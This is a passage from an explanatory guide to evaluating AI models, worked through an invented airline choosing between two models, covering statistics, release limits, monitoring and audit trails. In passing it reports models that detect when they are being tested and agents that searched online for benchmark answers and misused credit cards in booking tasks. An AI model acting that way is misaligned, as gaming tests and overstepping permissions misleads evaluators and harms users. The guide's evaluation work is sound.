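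Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complains that researchers kept citing this result as though it described current systems, a habit he calls underclaiming. On the same altered passages, BERT had reached 64 by 2018 and XLNet 69 by 2019, which halved the error rate. Underclaiming happens partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Anyone who reads such papers alongside the latest announcements will compare the strengths of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

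Bowman thinks findings of failure need more care than findings of success, because developers try to preserve successes in the next model and remove failures. He also warns that underclaiming can backfire. A company that sees its model working well will stop listening to critics who insist it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they are right about bias. He offers no data on how companies react, but the danger is plausible. He doesn't deny that hype is also a problem.

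Old failures don't always disappear, however, so they are worth testing for in new models. The best current models pass nearly all of HateCheck, but in Yoon and colleagues' 2026 study GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its original answer to about half of the negated questions.

### Before reporting a failure

The staff can check A's 12 failures in an hour or two:

1. Ask someone who did not write the test to label the failed sentences without seeing the expected answers.
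2. Make sure that A could have given the right answer. The label must be on its list, and the scoring software must recognise it.
3. Run the 20 plain compliments as well, in case A just favours one label.
4. Run the failed sentences several times and with a reworded prompt, in case the failures come from chance or from one set of instructions.
5. Write new sentences with the same kind of negation but a different structure.
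6. Search real messages for the pattern, and record how often it occurs and how often A gets it wrong.
7. Repeat the test on the newest version of the model.

If a model grader decides what counts as a failure, a person should also read the cases it flags. The report should follow Bowman's rule by stating what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. For A, the staff might write: "The current version of model A mislabelled 12 of 60 sentences from one template. Of those 12, 10 contained 'can't say I'. We wrote the template to test negation, and did not choose sentences because A failed them. About 2% of our messages contain a negated compliment, but we don't yet know how many use this phrase."

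## Combining scores and tests in a decision that others can check

The airline's results now point in different directions. Model A gets fewer fare-rule questions wrong, B writes more drafts that an agent could send unchanged, and the labelling scores are too close to separate the two. To reach a decision, the staff must settle what each result is for. (All the airline's numbers are still invented.)

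### From dozens of models to two

Public scores are most useful at the start, when the airline can't test every model on sale. The staff can drop any model that is far behind on benchmarks close to their work, costs too much, or can't read their customers' languages. That could leave A and B, but public scores give little help in choosing between them. Luck could explain B's 20-point lead on Arena, and A's lead on the public customer-service messages disappeared on new ones.

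On the airline's own items, A scored 81% and B scored 80%, so each would misdirect about a fifth of all messages, more than the 15% the airline can tolerate. B also gave wrong answers to 30 of 200 fare-rule questions. On these results, the airline should reject both models.

The staff therefore let each model refer a message to an agent when it is unsure, and they add the relevant fare rule to the prompt. They adjust the wording using one set of messages and keep another set for the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls tuning and testing on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. That split would suit the airline badly, because testing on only 250 of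 1,000 messages would widen the margin on a comparison like the earlier one from about 2 points to about 4. The guide adds that the number of tuning items usually matters more than their share, and a few hundred are enough to choose a prompt.

### Limits set before the test

Before the final test, the staff write down a limit for each kind of error. A model fails if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for any of its error rates is above the limit. If both models pass, the airline chooses the one with more drafts that an agent could send unchanged, or the cheaper one if the difference is within the margin of error. Agents judge the drafts without knowing which model wrote them.

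| Final test | Limit | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the wrong desk, of 1,000 messages | 15% | 118 (up to 13.9%) | 121 (up to 14.3%) |
| Negated compliments misread, of 150 new sentences | 25% | 24 (up to 22.7%) | 5 (up to 7.6%) |
| Drafts that promise too much, of 600 refund requests | 3% | 6 (up to 2.2%) | 9 (up to 2.8%) |
| Drafts an agent could send unchanged, of 400 | none | 280 | 316 |

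The limits reflect the harm each error does. Negated compliments make up about 2% of a million messages a year, so a 25% failure rate would misfile 5,000 complaints a year, which the staff think they could catch in other ways. A wrongly promised refund does far more harm, and a busy agent won't spot every one, so the limit on those errors is tight. A's trouble with "can't say I" is a fault, but it doesn't rule A out.

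Both models pass. Only B's draft was good enough on 76 of the 400 messages, and only A's was on 40, so the paired formula gives B a lead of 9 percentage points, plus or minus about 5. B is also three cents cheaper per message, so the airline chooses B.

One more bad promise from B would have reversed the decision. With ten in 600, B's upper limit would have been 3.04%, and the airline would have had to choose A, even though the difference between A's six and B's nine could easily be chance. With any fixed limit, a single case can decide a close result, but a larger test makes this less likely. If B had made the same share of bad promises in 2,000 refund requests, its upper limit would have been 2.1%. The staff must choose the size beforehand, because adding cases only when their favourite narrowly fails gives it extra chances to pass.

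A change in price could also reverse the choice. Suppose every message gets a draft and a bad draft costs a dollar of an agent's time to fix. B's nine-point lead is then worth nine cents a message, or about four cents at the low end of its interval. Even at the low end, B's price could rise by nearly seven cents a message before A became the better choice.

A manager might still want B after a tenth bad promise. Liang recommends a release gate that blocks any system that fails a critical test. He also recommends a written record of any exception, including who approved it and what risk remains, and a justification for every changed threshold, because changing a threshold can matter as much as changing the model.

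### After each update

The staff should run the tests again whenever the supplier updates B. For the refund test, they should compare the old and new versions on the same 600 requests. This is more reliable than repeating the test on new cases, which an unchanged B would fail about four times in ten if its true rate of bad promises is 1.5%. Suppose the new version makes a bad promise in 12 cases the old one handled correctly, and correctly handles three the old one got wrong. McNemar's test gives (12 − 3)² / 15, or 5.4, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the new version is probably worse. The staff should replace some cases each time, because B will gradually be tuned to any set they use for every update.

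B can also get worse without an announced update. The International Network warns that companies may run the same model with a shorter limit on its input, or with its internal numbers stored less precisely, and that total scores may not reveal this. Running the same small test every week would give the airline a chance of noticing.

Some faults will appear only in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, both conducted by NIST staff. It distinguishes six things to monitor: whether the system still works, whether the service is steady, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on people. It reports that methods were immature, that practitioners kept asking for guidance, and that how often to monitor and who should do it were still open questions.

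The airline can start by checking its own forecast. Based on the final test, it expects B to send about 12% of messages to the wrong desk. If agents have to forward 18% in the first month, the test messages were missing something that customers write about. Other signals are harder to interpret. If agents edit fewer drafts each month, B may be improving or the agents may have stopped reading the drafts. The staff could find out by planting a few drafts with known mistakes and counting how many the agents catch.

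### What the report must contain

Someone outside the airline, such as an auditor or another buyer, should be able to check all this. A report that lets them do this would include the following.

| Contents | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Purpose, limits and decision rule, dated before the test | Whether anyone moved a limit after seeing the scores |
| Each model's result on every item | The paired margin of error, and results for particular groups |
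| Prompts, model version, provider and settings | Whether a new run gives the same result |
| Number of runs per item, and how the staff combined them | How much of a gap is noise |
| Every prompt and model variant tried, including the discarded ones | Whether the score is the luckiest of many |
| Known faulty items, and the scores without them | Whether errors in the answer key decided the result |
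| Instructions for human judges and model graders, and how often they disagreed | Whether the verdicts are reliable |
| Links between the testers and the suppliers | Whether the testers had an interest in the outcome |

Most of these items also appear in official advice. The International Network asks evaluators to keep complete logs, including those of any model grader, and to record which settings they discarded. It also regards preregistration (writing down the plan before collecting data) as best practice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), adds the intended use, confidence intervals and conflicts of interest.

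Published results are usually hard for others to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

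These figures depend on what contributors entered in a shared repository. A setting that a developer published but nobody copied across counts as missing, so the true gaps may be smaller. Still, a buyer who finds a score on a website usually can't repeat the test from the public record, and usually has no second result to compare it with.

Standard forms are one remedy. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short summary to accompany each evaluation. Earlier forms that evaluators had to complete by hand did not catch on, so Reuel and colleagues fill in much of their version automatically from existing records.

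### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

Ganhotra proposes that each published score on a programming benchmark come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any requirements its tests assume but don't state, the steps taken against leaks, and the uncertainty that remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the organisers would publish a second score for that part. With this record, anyone could have recalculated the SWE-bench Verified scores after OpenAI found faulty tasks.

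The second score is easy to produce. Suppose 30 of the 140 messages that both models mislabelled in the airline's earlier comparison turn out to have wrong labels. Removing those 30 messages raises A's score from 81% to 83.5% and B's from 80% to 82.5%, so a reader can see that the wrong labels didn't create the gap between the models.

Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no results for competitors' models and didn't describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them, so the score is of little use to a buyer.

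An audit trail doesn't make a benchmark valid, but it is useful even though few buyers will read it, because one competent reader can find a fault and tell everyone else. Keeping one takes a careful evaluator little extra work, since they need most of these records anyway.

### Lessons from cars, drugs and aircraft

Audit trails let others check individual results. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, by Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and nine co-authors, goes further and draws three lessons from older industries for a science of evaluation.

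The first is to measure what happens in real use, before and after release. Engineers simulate an aircraft before anyone flies it, and researchers test drugs in staged trials. Doctors and manufacturers then report any harm from those drugs to a public database. Such reports revealed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

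The second is to keep revising what the tests measure. Efforts to make driving safer began with drivers, through lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. When deaths kept rising, attention moved to seat belts and how well a car protects the people inside it. European rules later added protection for pedestrians and cyclists.

The third lesson is that testing needs lasting institutions. A 1966 US law set up a road safety agency, and by the early 1980s its checks had led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres. The agency later estimated that 613,501 lives had been saved between 1960 and 2012. That count starts six years before the law, so the agency's work can't account for all of them.

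Weidinger and colleagues accept that generative AI is different in some ways. It has no single intended use, it can answer the same question differently each time, and people may form long relationships with it. Rapid change is a further difficulty. An approved drug stays the same for decades, but between September and November 2026, OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic moved from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2. By the time a two-year trial with customers ended, the model it tested would no longer be on sale.

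But software is also much quicker to retest. A crash test destroys a car, whereas the airline can run B on 1,000 messages overnight. The car industry is the closest match of the three because the same crash test stays in use as the cars change. The comparison with drug approval is narrower. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, just as the airline has approved B only for labelling messages and drafting replies that an agent will check. If the airline later wants to send B's replies unchecked, it needs a new evaluation.

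The comparison with aircraft is weakest for models that detect when they are being tested, since a wing behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. In 2015 the company admitted that software in the cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests.

Studies of people can't keep up with new model versions, because it takes months to learn whether agents grow careless or customers lose trust. Researchers can still make such studies worthwhile by concentrating on questions that will matter after the model changes, such as how agents check drafts, and using quick tests for each new version.

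### What broad testing costs

Weidinger and colleagues also argue that evaluation needs far more money. Running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the researchers use theirs free. The open models needed 20,000 hours on A100 data-centre chips, or more than two years on a single chip. By contrast, a researcher could run SQuAD or the GLUE tests on a laptop in a few hours.

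Agents cost more to test because each task takes many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models, or roughly $1.84 a run, and published all the logs. These showed agents searching for the benchmark online and misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a set of programming tasks with images can cost over $2,200 per model, so ten passes to average out the noise would cost more than $22,000. *EarlyEval* proposes predicting a run's outcome and stopping it early to save money.

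These sums would strain a university group's budget, but they are small compared with the sales of a company like Arena. Finding a funder with no stake in the result is the harder problem. A narrow evaluation is much cheaper. The airline's final test, for example, requires agents to read 2,000 drafts, which takes about 33 hours at one minute per draft.

### Who does this work in 2026

The main public body in the United States is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 before taking its current name. Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. According to NIST, in 2026 the centre evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek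 V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and agreed to support testing of AI that federal agencies buy.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring American "dominance" of international standards among the centre's tasks. The centre's measurements may still be correct, but other countries will want to repeat its tests of Chinese models before relying on the results.

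NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also from NIST, followed in August and sets out a four-stage method for organisations, such as airlines, that want to design their own assessments.

In July, NIST (2026) set out plans for AITE, a programme that tests models on secret data. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tasks so far: controlling quantum devices, checking variations in human genes, and recognising emergencies in images. Organisations can submit a model or a private dataset, and NIST publishes every submitted model's results and names the organisation behind it. NIST plans to add language tasks later, so AITE can't yet help the airline.

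The International Network connects such bodies in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It dates from 2024 and published its guide to automated testing in July 2026. The guide doesn't cover agents or how to interpret results. Britain's AISI offers Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Researchers in the EvalEval Coalition produced *Evaluation Cards*, which draws on a shared repository called Every Eval Ever.

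This is a modest start by the standard of the third lesson. CAISSI's agreements with developers and participation in AITE are both voluntary, and neither CAISSI nor AITE can recall a model. In car safety, by contrast, the campaigner Ralph Nader credited much of the progress to the enforcement of compulsory standards. The European Union has gone further on paper, with a code of practice that requires evaluations of general-purpose models to be valid and reproducible.

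### Open tests or secret ones

AITE's secret data conflict with Ganhotra's audit trail. Outsiders can find faults in a published test, as Luz de Araujo and Roth did in CheckList's files. Keeping a test secret avoids contamination, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it, as they do with Gray Swan's figures on cheating.

ISED suggests publishing part of a test and giving the rest to a neutral body. If the organisers split the items at random, comparing a model's scores on the two parts checks for contamination, as a parallel test does. But developers can generate new training material from whatever items they see, so according to ISED the hidden part must be large to reduce contamination much. Some tests, such as those with questions about making weapons, should stay secret for other reasons. Evaluators can describe how they built and checked these tests, and show the items only to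 trusted bodies.

The airline also cannot keep its test messages secret from a supplier once it sends them to the supplier's servers. The supplier may not have the correct labels, but it could write its own. The airline's contract should therefore forbid the supplier from training on the messages or keeping them longer than necessary.

For most tests, the best compromise is to keep the current items private, let an independent auditor inspect them, and publish them with every model's answers once new items have replaced them. Developers could then train on the old items without affecting the current test, and outsiders could check the earlier scores, though only after some delay. The airline would have to remove customers' names and booking references before publishing.
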